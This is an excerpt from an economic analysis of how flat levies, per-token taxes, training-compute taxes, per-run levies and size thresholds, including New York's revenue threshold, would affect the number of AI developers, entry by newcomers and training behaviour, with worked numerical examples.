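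A percentage tax on profit can act even more like a levy. Goerke studies a tax on operating profit that does not let firms deduct what they spent to enter. This tax reduces the number of firms but doesn't change how much each one wants to sell, since the output that maximizes profit also maximizes 90% of it. At 10%, each of the five developers pays 10 out of its operating profit of 100 and just breaks even, so the tax raises at most 50, the same as the levy. Sanders' equity levy would work the same way if the government took a tenth of each new developer's value without first letting investors recover their outlay.

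### Other demand curves

Some of these results depend on the assumption of a straight-line demand curve, including the result that a per-unit tax leaves the surviving firms exactly the same size. *Commodity taxation and imperfect competition* (Besley, 1989) analyzes other demand curves when firms can enter freely. As Hamilton restates the result, if the demand curve is convex, meaning that it flattens as sales grow, a per-unit tax raises the price by more than the tax and makes each firm smaller. If the curve is concave, meaning that it steepens as sales grow, the price rises by less than the tax and each firm grows.

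The formula for sales per developer helps explain this. A tax reduces total sales, which moves a market with convex demand to a steeper part of its demand curve. When demand is steeper (a larger b), each developer can hold a higher margin, so it needs fewer sales to repay its outlay. The remaining demand can then support more developers.

Suppose buyers spend a total of 2,500 on AI regardless of price. In Cournot competition, each of n developers then has an operating profit of 2,500 ÷ n². With five developers that is 100, so after an outlay of 90 each makes a profit of 10, as before. A fixed levy can still raise only 50 in total before a developer leaves, but the per-unit tax no longer affects operating profit. If running costs are 10 per unit, a tax of 10 per unit doubles the price, halves sales and raises 1,000, and all five developers stay.

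A more general version allows total spending to change. If S is total spending and ε is the elasticity of demand (the percentage fall in sales when the price rises by 1%), and ε is the same at every price, then

n = √(S ÷ (ε × (F + L)))

A per-unit tax affects the number of developers, n, only through total spending, S. When ε is above one, the higher price reduces total spending, so the market supports fewer developers. When ε is below one, total spending rises and the market can support more. A levy reduces n in both cases. If customers spend more in total when tokens get cheaper, demand is elastic and a token tax would reduce the number of developers, as it does in the straight-line example.

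Cournot's model also assumes that all developers sell the same product, but customers may well see differences between their AI models. *Environmental Policy under Imperfect Competition* (Requate, 2005) surveys pollution taxes in several kinds of market, including two standard models of differentiated products. In the basic version of Steven Salop's model, each customer buys a fixed amount from the firm that offers them the best combination of fit and price. In the basic version of the Dixit–Stiglitz model, customers spread their spending over all the varieties. A per-unit tax doesn't change the number of firms in Salop's model, where firms pass the tax fully into prices, or in the Dixit–Stiglitz model if total spending is fixed. A fixed levy reduces the number of firms in both models.

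The fixed levy lowers the number of firms that can survive under free entry for every demand curve considered here, while a per-unit tax can lower that number or raise it slightly. Peretto (2006), in *Effluent taxes, market structure, and the rate and direction of endogenous technological change*, finds that a tax on pollution raises the number of firms when they also choose how much to spend on research.

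### One newcomer against an established firm

The five-developer example assumes that every developer is still deciding whether to enter. *Environmental Taxes and Industry Monopolization* (Schoonbeek and de Vries, 2008) models a market that already has one firm. The government announces a tax on each unit of pollution, and a rival then decides whether to pay an entry cost. If the rival enters, the two firms compete as in Cournot's model. Otherwise, the established firm remains a monopolist.

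In their numerical example, the price is 10 − 2Q, running costs are zero, each unit of output causes 3 units of pollution, and entry costs 2. Without a tax, the rival would have an operating profit of about 5.56, well above its entry cost. A tax of 1.33 per unit of pollution, or 4 per unit of output, cuts that profit to 2, which equals the entry cost. At that rate or above, the rival stays out. The tax therefore preserves a monopoly, even though it applies equally to both firms and there is no fixed levy.

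This agrees with the free-entry formula, which gives n = 2 when t is 4. The advantage of a per-unit tax is weaker in a concentrated market. Buyers pay five-sixths of the tax when there are five sellers, two-thirds when there are two, and half when there is one. A fixed levy of 3.56 on each firm would also have kept the rival out, and just below that level the two firms would have paid 7.1 in total. The per-unit tax raises 8 just below its own limit, which is only about an eighth more, whereas with five developers it raised nearly three times as much as the fixed levy.

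When the tax reaches the limit and the rival stays out, the price rises from 6 to 7 and the established firm's profit from about 2 to 4.5. An established firm may therefore gain from a high tax that it must pay itself. Schoonbeek and de Vries ask when a government would deliberately choose such a tax. They measure welfare as profits, buyers' gains and tax revenue, minus the damage from pollution. The table gives their results for three levels of damage. Where there are two firms, the government sets the best rate that still allows entry, and where there is one, it sets a rate of 1.33 to keep the rival out.

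| Damage per unit of pollution | Best tax with two firms | Welfare with two firms | Welfare with one firm | Established firm's profit with two firms | Its profit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 0.28 | 7.30 | 6.90 | 4.65 | 4.50 |
| 1.35 | 0.36 | 6.85 | 6.67 | 4.43 | 4.50 |
| 1.40 | 0.43 | 6.41 | 6.45 | 4.21 | 4.50 |

At damage of 1.30, the government and the established firm both prefer competition, because keeping the rival out would require a much higher tax. At 1.35, the firm prefers a monopoly but the government still prefers competition. At 1.40, both prefer a monopoly, so the best tax jumps from 0.43 to 1.33. The monopolist sells about half as much as the two firms would together, and total damage falls from 12.18 to 6.30.

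I would not be right to read this as a general argument for monopoly in dangerous industries.

The difference in welfare at 1.40 is tiny (6.45 against 6.41), and it includes the entry cost that the economy saves when the rival stays out. The government also has no other tool, so it can reduce pollution only by raising the tax that blocks entry. The example is still a useful warning that an established AI developer may support a high token tax mainly to keep rivals out.

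The tax stops only the newcomer in this model because the established firm has no entry cost left to pay. Likewise, if all five developers in the five-developer market had already spent their 90, none would leave when the per-unit tax passed 3.08, because that money would be sunk. A yearly levy would drive them out only if it exceeded their operating profit. The free-entry number matters again when they have to pay for their next model, which in AI is usually soon.

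### Newcomers with higher running costs

A newcomer may also pay more to serve each customer, perhaps because it rents its chips or runs them less efficiently. Suppose the first four developers are as before, but the fifth has running costs of $1.60 per million tokens instead of $1, or 6 more per unit in the example's units. Like the followers that Goldstein and Salib describe, it also spent 22.5 instead of 90 to build its model.

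The four established developers now sell 11 units each and the newcomer sells 5. The newcomer's operating profit is 25, so its net profit is 2.5, the same return on its outlay as the fifth developer earned before.

| | Fifth developer with equal running costs | Fifth developer with higher running costs |
|---|---|---|
| Largest levy it can survive | 10 | 2.5 |
| Largest per-unit tax it can survive | 3.08 | 1.54 |
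| Most the levy raises from all five | 50 | 12.5 |
| Most the per-unit tax raises from all five | 146 | 73 |

The per-unit tax is no longer neutral, because every developer loses the same number of sales and that loss is a larger share of a small developer's total. A tax of 1 takes nearly 7% of the newcomer's operating profit but 3% of an established developer's. The levy still hurts the newcomer more than the per-unit tax does, because it charges a developer with 5 units of sales as much as one with 11. The per-unit tax can now raise almost six times as much revenue as the levy before the newcomer leaves, up from about three times.

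That conclusion depends on the newcomer having little of whatever the government taxes. A newcomer that sold huge volumes of very cheap tokens could owe more under a per-token tax than under a fixed levy that raised the same total revenue. Its survival would depend on how far it could raise its prices.

With some demand curves, a per-unit tax can help a high-cost entrant. Ritz (2010), in *A new version of Edgeworth's taxation paradox*, gives an example with a demand elasticity of 2 at every price. An established firm has running costs of 1, and a potential entrant has running costs of 1.5 and an entry cost of 130. Without a tax, the entrant would make an operating profit of 120, so it stays out and the established firm charges 2. With a tax of 0.2 per unit, the entrant's operating profit would be about 151, so it enters and the price falls to about 1.93.

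The entrant gains because the price rises by more than the tax when the two firms compete. With both in the market, the tax of 0.2 would raise the price by about 0.27. The entrant's margin would grow by 40%, from 0.17 to 0.23, while its sales would fall by only about 10%. The established firm's margin would grow by the same absolute amount, but from a much higher starting point, so the gain would not make up for its lost sales.

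Ritz stresses that the effect occurs only under special conditions. The entrant's market share has to be below a third in this example, its entry cost has to fall within a narrow range, and demand cannot be linear. A fixed levy could not produce the effect under any demand curve in this model, because the levy would take money from the entrant without raising its margin.

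## What changes when the tax falls on training?

A training-compute tax is legally a per-unit tax, but once training ends it is a fixed cost, like a flat levy. At $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $100 million in tax, however many tokens the developer later sells. The developer could halve that tax by training with half as much compute, but could not reduce a flat levy this way.

Under a tax on all computing, a developer would keep paying after its model went on sale. *AI Cap-and-Trade* estimates that the largest training runs are approaching 10²⁷ FLOP, and that OpenAI uses about as much in a year to answer prompts. If these rough figures are right, a training tax at the same rate would cost such a developer $1 billion once, and a tax on all computing would cost it another $1 billion for each year of use.

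The developer also owes a training tax before it has any revenue from the model, so a newcomer has to raise the money from investors. *AI Cap-and-Trade* suggests that companies could pay a deposit before training, in proportion to the energy they use, and get part of it back if the model turns out to be efficient. A newcomer would have to raise that money too. Even if the deposit were fully refunded, tying up $100 million for a year would cost a newcomer $20 million if its investors want a 20% return. An established company that borrows at 6% would pay only $6 million.

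### When developers compete on quality

The previous section took the five developers' spending on development as given. Real developers choose how much to train, partly to beat their rivals, and a tax can change that choice. *Sunk costs and market structure* (Sutton, 1991) provides a standard model of this kind of competition. It has three stages, as Arvas (2014) explains in *İçsel Batık Maliyetler ve Piyasa Yapısı*. Firms first decide whether to enter and pay a set-up cost, which Arvas likens to an entry fee. They then choose how much to spend on quality, through research or advertising, and finally compete on quantity as in Cournot's model. Sutton tested the theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries, so the book's evidence does not cover software.

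The tax results below were derived for this report from a simple version of that framework and do not come from Sutton's book. Suppose buyers spend a total of S on AI whatever the price, and N identical developers share the market. There is no set-up cost, and a model of quality u costs an amount proportional to u^β. A high β means each improvement costs much more than the last.

If one developer's quality is x times its rivals', its operating profit is

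operating profit = S × (1 − (N − 1) ÷ (1 + (N − 1)x))²

When all models are equally good, x is 1 and each developer earns S ÷ N². If one developer makes its model 1% better, it wins customers from the others and its operating profit rises by about 2 × (N + 1/N − 2)%, which is 4.5% with four developers and 6.4% with five. The gain is larger with more developers because each has a smaller share of the market and more customers to win.

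Making the model 1% better also raises the developer's outlay by about β%. Free entry pushes profits down until operating profit equals outlay, so the gain and the cost balance when the two percentages are the same:

N + 1/N − 2 = β ÷ 2

With β = 6.4, the market has five developers. If buyers' total spending, S, is 100, each developer has an operating profit of 4 and spends all of it on training. The equation for the number of developers does not include S, so doubling S would not bring in a sixth developer, and the five would each spend 8 on training. If the outlay were fixed at 4, a market of 200 would have room for seven.

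Suppose the government taxes training at 25% of its cost. Every level of quality becomes 25% more expensive, but a 1% improvement still raises the bill by 6.4%. The tax rate therefore drops out of the equation and N stays at five. Each developer now has to cover both training and tax from its operating profit of 4, so it spends 3.2 on training and 0.8 on tax.

A flat levy does affect the number of developers, because a developer cannot reduce it by choosing a lower quality. With five developers, each would still want to spend 4 on training and would have nothing left for the levy, so one leaves. The remaining four each have an operating profit of 6.25 and spend about 4.39 on training, so each can pay a levy of up to about 1.86.

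| | No charge | 25% training tax | Levy of about 1.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Training outlay of each, before tax | 4.00 | 3.20 | 4.39 |
| Tax or levy on each | 0 | 0.80 | 1.86 |
| Training outlay of all developers | 20.0 | 16.0 | 17.6 |
| Revenue for the government | 0 | 4.0 | 7.4 |

The levy looks especially harsh because the five developers exactly break even before it. If β is 7, there are still five developers, but each spends about 3.66 on training and makes a profit of 0.34. A levy of up to 0.34 then drives out no developers, and a levy between 0.34 and about 2.23 drives out one. The training tax still drives out none, however high its rate, because each developer's combined spending on training and tax stays at 3.66 and its profit doesn't change.

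In this model, developers can pay a tax on training without losing profit because much of their training spending only cancels out their rivals' spending. A developer that cut back alone would lose a lot of business, but when all five cut back by a fifth, none of them loses customers to another.

The levy also leads each of the four remaining developers to train about 10% more than before, because a larger share of the market makes quality more valuable to it. If the danger comes mainly from the most capable model, the levy could increase that danger, while the training tax reduces it by making every developer train less.

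Buyers are worse off under either charge. In *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, Ford and Stern (2011) measure buyers' benefit by the ratio of quality to price, and find that it can rise as a market grows even though the number of firms falls. By that measure, the training tax in the example makes buyers 3.4% worse off, because it lowers quality by 3.4% and doesn't change the price. The levy raises quality by 1.5% but raises the price by 6.7%, so the ratio falls by about 4.9%. The levy would be worse for buyers even if it raised no more money than the training tax. A levy of 1 would raise the same 4 as the training tax, but it would hurt buyers as much as the larger levy in the table because it would still drive out the fifth developer.

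### Why a token tax also leaves five developers

Buyers' total spending is fixed here, so a charge on each token does not change operating profits, just as it didn't when the outlay was given. The number of developers and their training also stay the same.

The effect of a tax that takes money out of the market depends on whether developers can choose how much to spend. Suppose the government takes 20% of the value of all sales, so that developers share 80 instead of 100. If each must spend 4, the market has room for √(80 ÷ 4), or about 4.5 developers, and the fifth has to leave. If developers choose their own quality, all five stay and spend 3.2 each. The tax reduces the profit from being in the market and the reward for a better model in the same proportion, so developers can adjust by training less.

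The 20% sales tax has the same effect on training as the 25% training tax, but it raises 20 instead of 4 and increases the price by 25%. A government that wanted revenue would have reason to prefer the sales tax. If it wanted smaller models and cheap access to them, the training tax would achieve both while collecting much less money.

### Minimum budgets and unequal developers

The result for the training tax depends on developers being able to spend less on training. Suppose a developer must spend at least 4 to train a model that anyone will buy, and spending more brings no benefit. A 25% tax then raises each developer's cost from 4 to 5, exactly as a flat levy of 1 would. The market can now support √(100 ÷ 5), or about 4.5 developers, so one of the five leaves.

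Ford and Stern show how a market can move from one case to the other. In Sutton's full model, firms spend only the set-up cost while the market is small, so they do not choose how much to spend. Once the market passes a critical size, they also start competing on quality. A flat levy would add to the set-up cost, as would a training tax to the extent that the set-up cost consisted of training.

A mixture is probably more realistic. Suppose each developer has to spend 1 on training before any of its spending improves quality, and the rest works as before with β = 6.4. The market then has four developers, each with about 0.86 to spare. A training tax raises this compulsory spending, so the fourth developer leaves when the rate passes about 86%. If the compulsory 1 went on salaries and offices instead, the market would still have four developers, but no rate of training tax would remove one.

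The developers in the model are also identical, unlike real ones. If one training run in ten fails at an experienced developer and three in ten fail at a newcomer, the experienced developer needs about 1.1 runs per success and the newcomer about 1.4. The newcomer would therefore owe almost 30% more tax for the same finished AI model. Another simplification is that buyers spend 100 however good the AI models are. If better AI models bring in new customers, a tax that makes all of them worse would shrink the market, and developers would no longer avoid a loss.

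Irwin and colleagues object that a FLOP tax shrinks as software becomes more efficient. In their example, a model that produces the same 1,000 tokens with half the FLOP owes half the tax. That example holds output constant. In the quality model, however, a discovery that halved the FLOP needed for any given quality would not reduce the tax bill, because all five developers would use the savings to build better models. The tax would still become less effective at limiting danger, since each taxed FLOP would produce more capability.

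### What counts as training

A government also has to decide which computing to tax. The final run that produces a released model is a small part of what developers spend, though it is the obvious thing to tax. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Apart from final runs, the companies' spending went to experiments, synthetic data (text that models write for training other models), and models they never released.

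The next table applies a 25% tax to the final runs alone, assuming nobody changes plans. The OpenAI figures are for 2024, and the others each cover twelve months ending in 2025.

| Developer | Spending on R&D computing | Share for final runs | Tax | Tax as a share of R&D computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $120 million | 2.4% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $6.6 million | 3.1% |
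| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $8.0 million | 5.7% |

The tax would fall on more than twice as large a share of MiniMax's costs as of OpenAI's. Other followers could face the same problem. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders what works, skip many of the experiments, and put more of its computing into final runs. A tax on final runs would then miss most of the leader's costs but less of the follower's. The evidence for this pattern is thin, as they acknowledge. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% if they leave out its Hailuo models, whose training budget they had to guess.

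A follower may save more by copying than the tax costs it. Training on a better model's answers can be a cheap way to improve, and a training tax would make it more attractive because only the original developer pays tax on the expensive discoveries. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with its Claude models to train on.

Taxing only final runs would also give developers a reason to move work out of them. Existing definitions leave room for this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, excludes the experimental "derisking" runs that precede a final run when it estimates the cost of OpenAI's models. Developers often have to run large experiments to learn whether a new method still works at scale, which Epoch AI gives as one reason experiments take up most of the computing budget at AI labs. Exempting experiments would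 therefore leave most development spending untaxed, but taxing them would make it more expensive to find the efficient methods that help small developers compete.

The unit also matters, because a tax per FLOP raises some developers' costs by a larger percentage than others'. Denain and Wu assume that developers rent chips for about $1.50 to $3 an hour and use roughly 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed in ordinary training. At $2 an hour and 25% of peak speed, 10¹⁸ FLOP cost about $2.25, so a tax of $1 adds about 45% to the cost. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, uses the chips less efficiently. At 10% of peak speed, 10¹⁸ FLOP cost about $5.60, and the same tax adds only 18%.

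A tax per FLOP would push developers toward reinforcement learning and small experiments, which do less arithmetic per dollar. It would also add a larger percentage to the training costs of a company with cheap, well-run chips than to those of a newcomer that rents chips at a high price. That helps the newcomer a little, though both pay the same dollar amount in tax for the same run. Like a charge per token, a charge per FLOP becomes a larger percentage of the price as prices fall.

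### A levy on each training run

A government could instead charge for every run, whatever its size. A developer that trains more often pays more, but it also has newer models to sell. Suppose each run costs f, the levy is L, and the developer makes m evenly spaced runs a year. It loses sales as its newest model gets older. If that loss comes to s ÷ m a year, the total cost is

yearly cost = m × (f + L) + s ÷ m

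The cost is lowest when one more run would cost as much as it saves in lost sales, which gives

m = √(s ÷ (f + L))

A levy that quadruples the cost of a run therefore halves the number of runs. In the table, a run costs $100 million without the levy and s is $1.6 billion. With four runs a year, the model on sale is six weeks old on average, and its age costs the developer $400 million in lost sales.

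| Levy per run | Runs a year | Levies paid in a year | Lost sales in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4.0 | $0 | $400 million |
| $100 million | 2.8 | $283 million | $566 million |
| $300 million | 2.0 | $600 million | $800 million |
| $800 million | 1.3 | $1,067 million | $1,200 million |

A $300 million levy on each training run cuts the developer's runs from four a year to two, so it raises $600 million, half of what it would raise if the developer still made four. The developer is $800 million a year worse off, because it pays $600 million in levies and loses $400 million in sales but saves only $200 million by making fewer runs. With a levy of $10 million, a tenth of the cost of a run, the developer trains only about 5% less often.

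A small developer has fewer sales to lose, so it trains less often and pays fewer levies. If its sales are a quarter of the large developer's, s is $400 million, and it makes two runs a year without a levy and one with a levy of $300 million. It then pays half as much as the large developer, which is twice as large a share of its revenue. A per-run levy therefore weighs on small developers less than a flat annual levy, which would take four times as large a share from the small developer as from the large one, but more than a tax on the value of sales, which would take the same share from both.

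This calculation holds s fixed, but an old model loses more sales when rivals release new ones often. As an extreme case, suppose s is $400 million times the number of runs each rival makes in a year. If all developers are identical, the number of runs each makes in a year is $400 million divided by the cost of a run, including the levy. Each developer still makes four runs a year without a levy, but a $300 million levy now cuts that to one instead of two.

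In that case each developer's yearly cost is $800 million with or without the levy. With the levy, each developer does fewer runs but loses no more sales than before, because its rivals have slowed down too. As with the training tax, developers offset the levy by doing fewer runs, so it would not discourage entry. The actual effect is probably between the two cases, because some customers will put off buying AI until models improve, whoever makes them. So a per-run levy could reduce the number of developers, but by less than the first calculation implies.

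### Bigger runs and older models

Developers could also respond to a per-run levy by making fewer, larger runs. A developer with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to use for training in a year could make four runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or two runs of 2 × 10²⁶. A tax of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP would cost it $400 million either way. A levy of $300 million per run would cost it $1.2 billion for four runs but only $600 million for two. The levy therefore encourages developers to merge runs, which is bad if larger models are more dangerous.

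Recent trends suggest that developers have room to respond to a per-run levy with one very large run. OpenAI used to increase training computing about a hundredfold with each generation of its GPT models, but GPT-5, released in 2025, used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI does not see this as a lasting change and points out that developers kept building data centres, so they have more computing relative to the size of their training runs. It also reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Much of that may go to serving customers and running experiments. Still, a developer with growing data centres could carry out a very large run more easily than a newcomer with a few thousand rented chips.

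Developers can keep training an old model instead of starting a new run. Denain and Wu think the unreleased models that OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai sell directly to some customers are probably either smaller than the public ones or the result of a little extra training on the same base. A levy on new base models alone would give developers a reason to do more of this extra training. Buyers would then get a series of updates to an ageing model, and the government would collect very little.

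A tax on FLOP also gives an advantage to established developers that further train their existing models, unless the tax applies to models trained before it began. Suppose an established developer has a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train before the tax and improves it with another 10²⁵. At $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, it owes $10 million. A newcomer that trains an equivalent model from scratch owes $110 million. The newcomer could avoid most of the difference by starting from a model that another company has made freely available, if a good enough one exists and its licence permits this.

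Developers could avoid a per-run levy by continuing to train an existing model. A regulator could prevent this by adding up all the computing that has gone into a model, as New York does when it decides which models count as frontier models. It might charge the levy again each time the total rose by another 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers would then save nothing by merging runs, and they would pay about as much for a long series of updates as for one large run. But the levy would rise in steps with total computing, making it in effect a training-compute tax.

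## What do thresholds do to entry?

A levy that applies only above a threshold makes it more expensive to become a large developer, but not to start a company. It can let a small entrant survive while discouraging it from growing into a serious rival.

Both effects appear in the five-developer market from earlier. The newcomer, which has higher running costs, sells 500 trillion tokens and takes in about $1.05 billion, while the other four take in $2.31 billion each. A levy on every developer can raise at most $125 million before the newcomer leaves. If the government charges only developers with revenue above $1.5 billion, it can collect $200 million from each of the other four, or $800 million in total, without driving out the newcomer. The levy could rise to about $280 million each before an established developer would do better to cut its sales nearly in half to bring its revenue below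 the threshold.

Now suppose the newcomer's running costs fall to match its rivals'. Without a levy, each of the five firms would sell a quadrillion tokens and earn an operating profit of $1 billion. With the $200 million levy, the newcomer would keep $800 million if it sold as much as the others. It would keep about $870 million if it sold only about 630 trillion tokens, which would hold its revenue to the $1.5 billion threshold. So it limits its sales to stay at the threshold. Its rivals pick up part of the business it turns away, and the price settles at about $2.05 per million tokens instead of $2.00.

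The levy also has some effect on whether people start companies, because investors pay partly for the chance that a startup will become large. If a startup has a one-in-ten chance of ever passing the threshold, a levy of $100 million a year lowers its expected profit by $10 million a year. That is far less than the $100 million a year it would owe if the levy applied to every company.

### The gap above the line

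Suppose a developer has revenue of exactly $500 million and will owe $100 million a year as soon as it earns more. Each extra dollar of revenue leaves 40 cents after running costs. If it grows by $50 million, it gains $20 million and pays $100 million. It has to add $250 million of revenue before the extra profit covers the levy, so growth does not pay until revenue passes $750 million. In general, if L is the levy and m is the margin on extra revenue,

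gap = L ÷ m

| Yearly levy | Gap with a 20% margin | Gap with a 40% margin | Gap with a 60% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $25 million | $12.5 million | $8.3 million |
| $25 million | $125 million | $62.5 million | $41.7 million |
| $100 million | $500 million | $250 million | $167 million |

With a 40% margin, a $5 million levy blocks growth only between $500 million and $512.5 million, which few developers would notice. This range is wider for a developer with thin margins, such as a newcomer that rents its chips, so the same levy holds it back longer than it does an established rival of the same size.

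The formula assumes that the developer can win extra customers without cutting its price. If it has to cut prices to grow, the gap is wider. In the five-developer market, the established developers have a margin of about 52%, so the formula predicts that a $280 million levy would block about $535 million of revenue. But an established developer would give up $810 million of revenue to avoid that levy, because selling less also lets it charge more.

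The gap matters less to developers that expect to grow quickly. A developer that doubles its revenue from $400 million to $800 million in a year never spends a year in the gap. One that grows by 30% a year from $500 million is $40 million worse off in its first year above the line than if it had stood still, and comes out ahead in the third year. At 10% annual growth, it doesn't come out ahead until the eighth. The levy therefore mostly stops developers that expect to level off between $500 million and $750 million, perhaps because they serve one profession or one language. These developers might have become useful rivals to the leaders in their own niche.

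New York's revenue test uses the previous calendar year, which softens the effect. A developer that passes $500 million in 2027 would first qualify in 2028, so it keeps a year of extra profit before it owes anything. With that delay, the developer growing by 30% a year would never be worse off than if its revenue had stayed flat, even with a $100 million levy.

### Charging only the excess

A government can avoid the gap by charging only for revenue above the threshold. A 20% charge on revenue above $500 million also takes $100 million from a developer with $1 billion, but it takes only $50 million at $750 million and almost nothing at $501 million. A developer that would keep 40 cents of each extra dollar without the charge still keeps 20 cents with it, so growing always raises its profit.

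That is true only if growth costs nothing beyond running costs. Suppose a developer has to spend 30 cents on sales staff and discounts to win each extra dollar of revenue. Above the threshold, it would lose 10 cents on each extra dollar under the 20% charge. Under the flat levy, it would still gain 10 cents once it had passed the gap. A flat levy above a threshold thus discourages developers near the threshold from growing, while a charge on the excess slightly discourages all the larger ones.

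A phased levy is a compromise. It could start at zero when a developer's revenue reaches $500 million and rise steadily with revenue to a maximum of $100 million. If that rise is spread over more than $250 million of additional revenue, a developer with a 40% margin still gains from every step of growth. The largest developers pay a flat $100 million, which does not increase with their next sale.

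A per-unit tax can also have a gap. If a 3% tax on sales exempts developers with revenue below $500 million but applies to all the revenue of those above it, a developer's tax bill jumps by $15 million at the threshold. The developer then needs about $40 million more revenue to make up the loss. Taxing only revenue above $500 million removes the jump but costs the government $15 million a year for each developer above the threshold.

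### Avoiding the threshold without shrinking

Developers may be able to avoid a threshold without giving up any business. Faivre and Cen call size thresholds for AI, such as limits on training compute or parameter count, brittle, and expect companies to restructure around them. A company could relabel a system or alter its design slightly so that it falls outside the definition but does nearly the same job. It could also split into several specialized firms. Faivre and Cen warn that near a threshold, a small change in tax can cause a large response, such as a move to another jurisdiction, rather than a small cut in the harmful activity.

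A revenue threshold can give a large developer a reason to split up. A developer with $800 million in revenue could put its models in one company and its consumer products in another, each with $400 million. If both fell below the threshold for a $100 million annual levy, the split would save up to $100 million a year, less legal costs and the inconvenience of running two companies, without making the public any safer.

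New York blocks this move by adding together the revenue of companies under common control. But the rule can make a startup less valuable to a buyer. If a company with $10 billion in revenue buys a frontier developer with $300 million, the developer exceeds the revenue threshold by the following year. If the levy were $100 million, the buyer would offer less for the developer, and founders who hoped to sell would have less reason to start. The developer might instead stay independent and keep competing with the would-be buyer. A minority investor doesn't count as an affiliate unless it has control, so the rule also favours raising money from several investors over selling to one.

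Faivre and Cen suggest basing taxes on what tax officials can already observe, such as profits, sales or electricity, because this avoids arguments about what counts as a large model. They accept that such taxes can miss harmful activity and fall on harmless activity. Revenue is harder to disguise than model design, but it is a poor measure of danger because a laboratory can train a very capable model before it has any customers.

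Economists will not be able to measure how AI developers respond to New York's threshold for some time, because the law is not yet in force. They usually look for bunching, which means unusually many firms just below a cutoff and unusually few just above it. But only a handful of developers are near $500 million, so if one or two stopped just below it, economists could not tell whether the levy or chance was the reason.

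### Sharing a fixed budget

When developers split an office's costs equally, as they might in New York, each entry lowers the other developers' bills and each exit raises them. If n developers share a budget of E, an entry saves each of them E ÷ (n(n + 1)), and an exit adds E ÷ (n(n − 1)) to each remaining developer's bill.

When payers split the budget equally, crossing the threshold costs the first developer the most. With a budget of $20 million and a 40% margin, a sole payer owes the full $20 million and needs $50 million of additional revenue to recover it. A sixth payer owes $3.3 million and needs about $8.3 million.

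Splitting a regulator's costs equally among developers above a threshold gives those developers a reason to want the threshold lower, because each new payer reduces their bills. The saving is smaller if each new payer also adds to the regulator's work. If the office needs $10 million for its core staff and $2 million for each developer it oversees, five developers pay $4 million each and ten pay $3 million each.

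Equal shares can, in principle, set off a chain of exits. Suppose five developers sell unrelated products and earn yearly profits of $10 million, $12 million, $16 million, $22 million and $40 million. Their combined profit of $100 million would cover a budget of $55 million. But an equal share is $11 million, so the least profitable developer leaves. The share rises to $13.75 million and the next one leaves, then to $18.3 million, and so on until the last developer faces the whole $55 million and leaves. If shares were proportional to profit, each developer would pay 55% of its profit and all five would stay.

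Such a collapse is much less likely when developers compete for the same customers. If one of the five identical developers in the earlier market leaves, each remaining developer's operating profit rises from $1 billion to $1.44 billion, far more than its share of the regulator's budget is likely to rise. A regulator with no developers left to oversee could also cut its budget.

New York's statute does not require equal shares, and the law firm Davis Polk (2026) advises companies to watch for the state's rules. If shares are proportional to revenue, the jump at the threshold almost disappears. A developer with just over $500 million in revenue, joining others with a combined $100 billion, would owe about $100,000 of a $20 million budget, and its gap would be about $250,000.

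California has the same thresholds but no assessment, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026). A developer that crosses both thresholds takes on new safety duties in either state, so the assessment is only part of the added cost. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A developer could avoid the assessment by staying out of New York, but losing its customers there would cost more than the small amount it saved.

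### Thresholds set by training compute

A compute threshold can apply to a developer before it has earned anything. New York's law originally used compute to decide which developers were large. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an amendment replaced that test with one based on revenue. This helps newcomers because a laboratory can now spend investors' money on a frontier model and owe no assessment until it has substantial sales.

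Startups that adapt other companies' models also seem to stay under the threshold. Because fine-tuning counts toward a model's total computing, a modified version of a large free model could be a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer in the New York State Senate text refers to the computing that the person "has used, or intends to use", so a startup that adds a small amount of training to somebody else's model would apparently not qualify. A tax law without those words could charge a company with ten employees for a training run that Meta or Alibaba paid for.

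Developers can probably avoid a compute threshold more easily than a revenue threshold. They choose the size of a training run so that the last bit of computing barely pays for itself, so a slightly smaller run reduces their profit very little. Suppose doubling the computing in a run raises the developer's operating profit by about 15%, and computing costs $2.25 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, as in the earlier example. The table shows how much profit a developer loses by cutting its run to 10²⁶ FLOP.

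| Best run without a levy | Profit lost by cutting it to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $5 million |
| 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $19 million |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $66 million |
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $216 million |

A one-time levy of just over $5 million is enough to make a developer cut its training run by a fifth. A levy of $100 million would hold back developers that wanted to use up to about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers that wanted much larger runs would pay the levy and go ahead, which helps the leaders keep their lead. Holding developers below the threshold may be what a regulator wants if the danger comes from crossing some level of capability near it, but the levy does little about danger from the very largest models.

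The threshold also has to be set at the right level, and recent evidence suggests that 10²⁶ FLOP may not be. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of how its models have improved. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. The FLOP count includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

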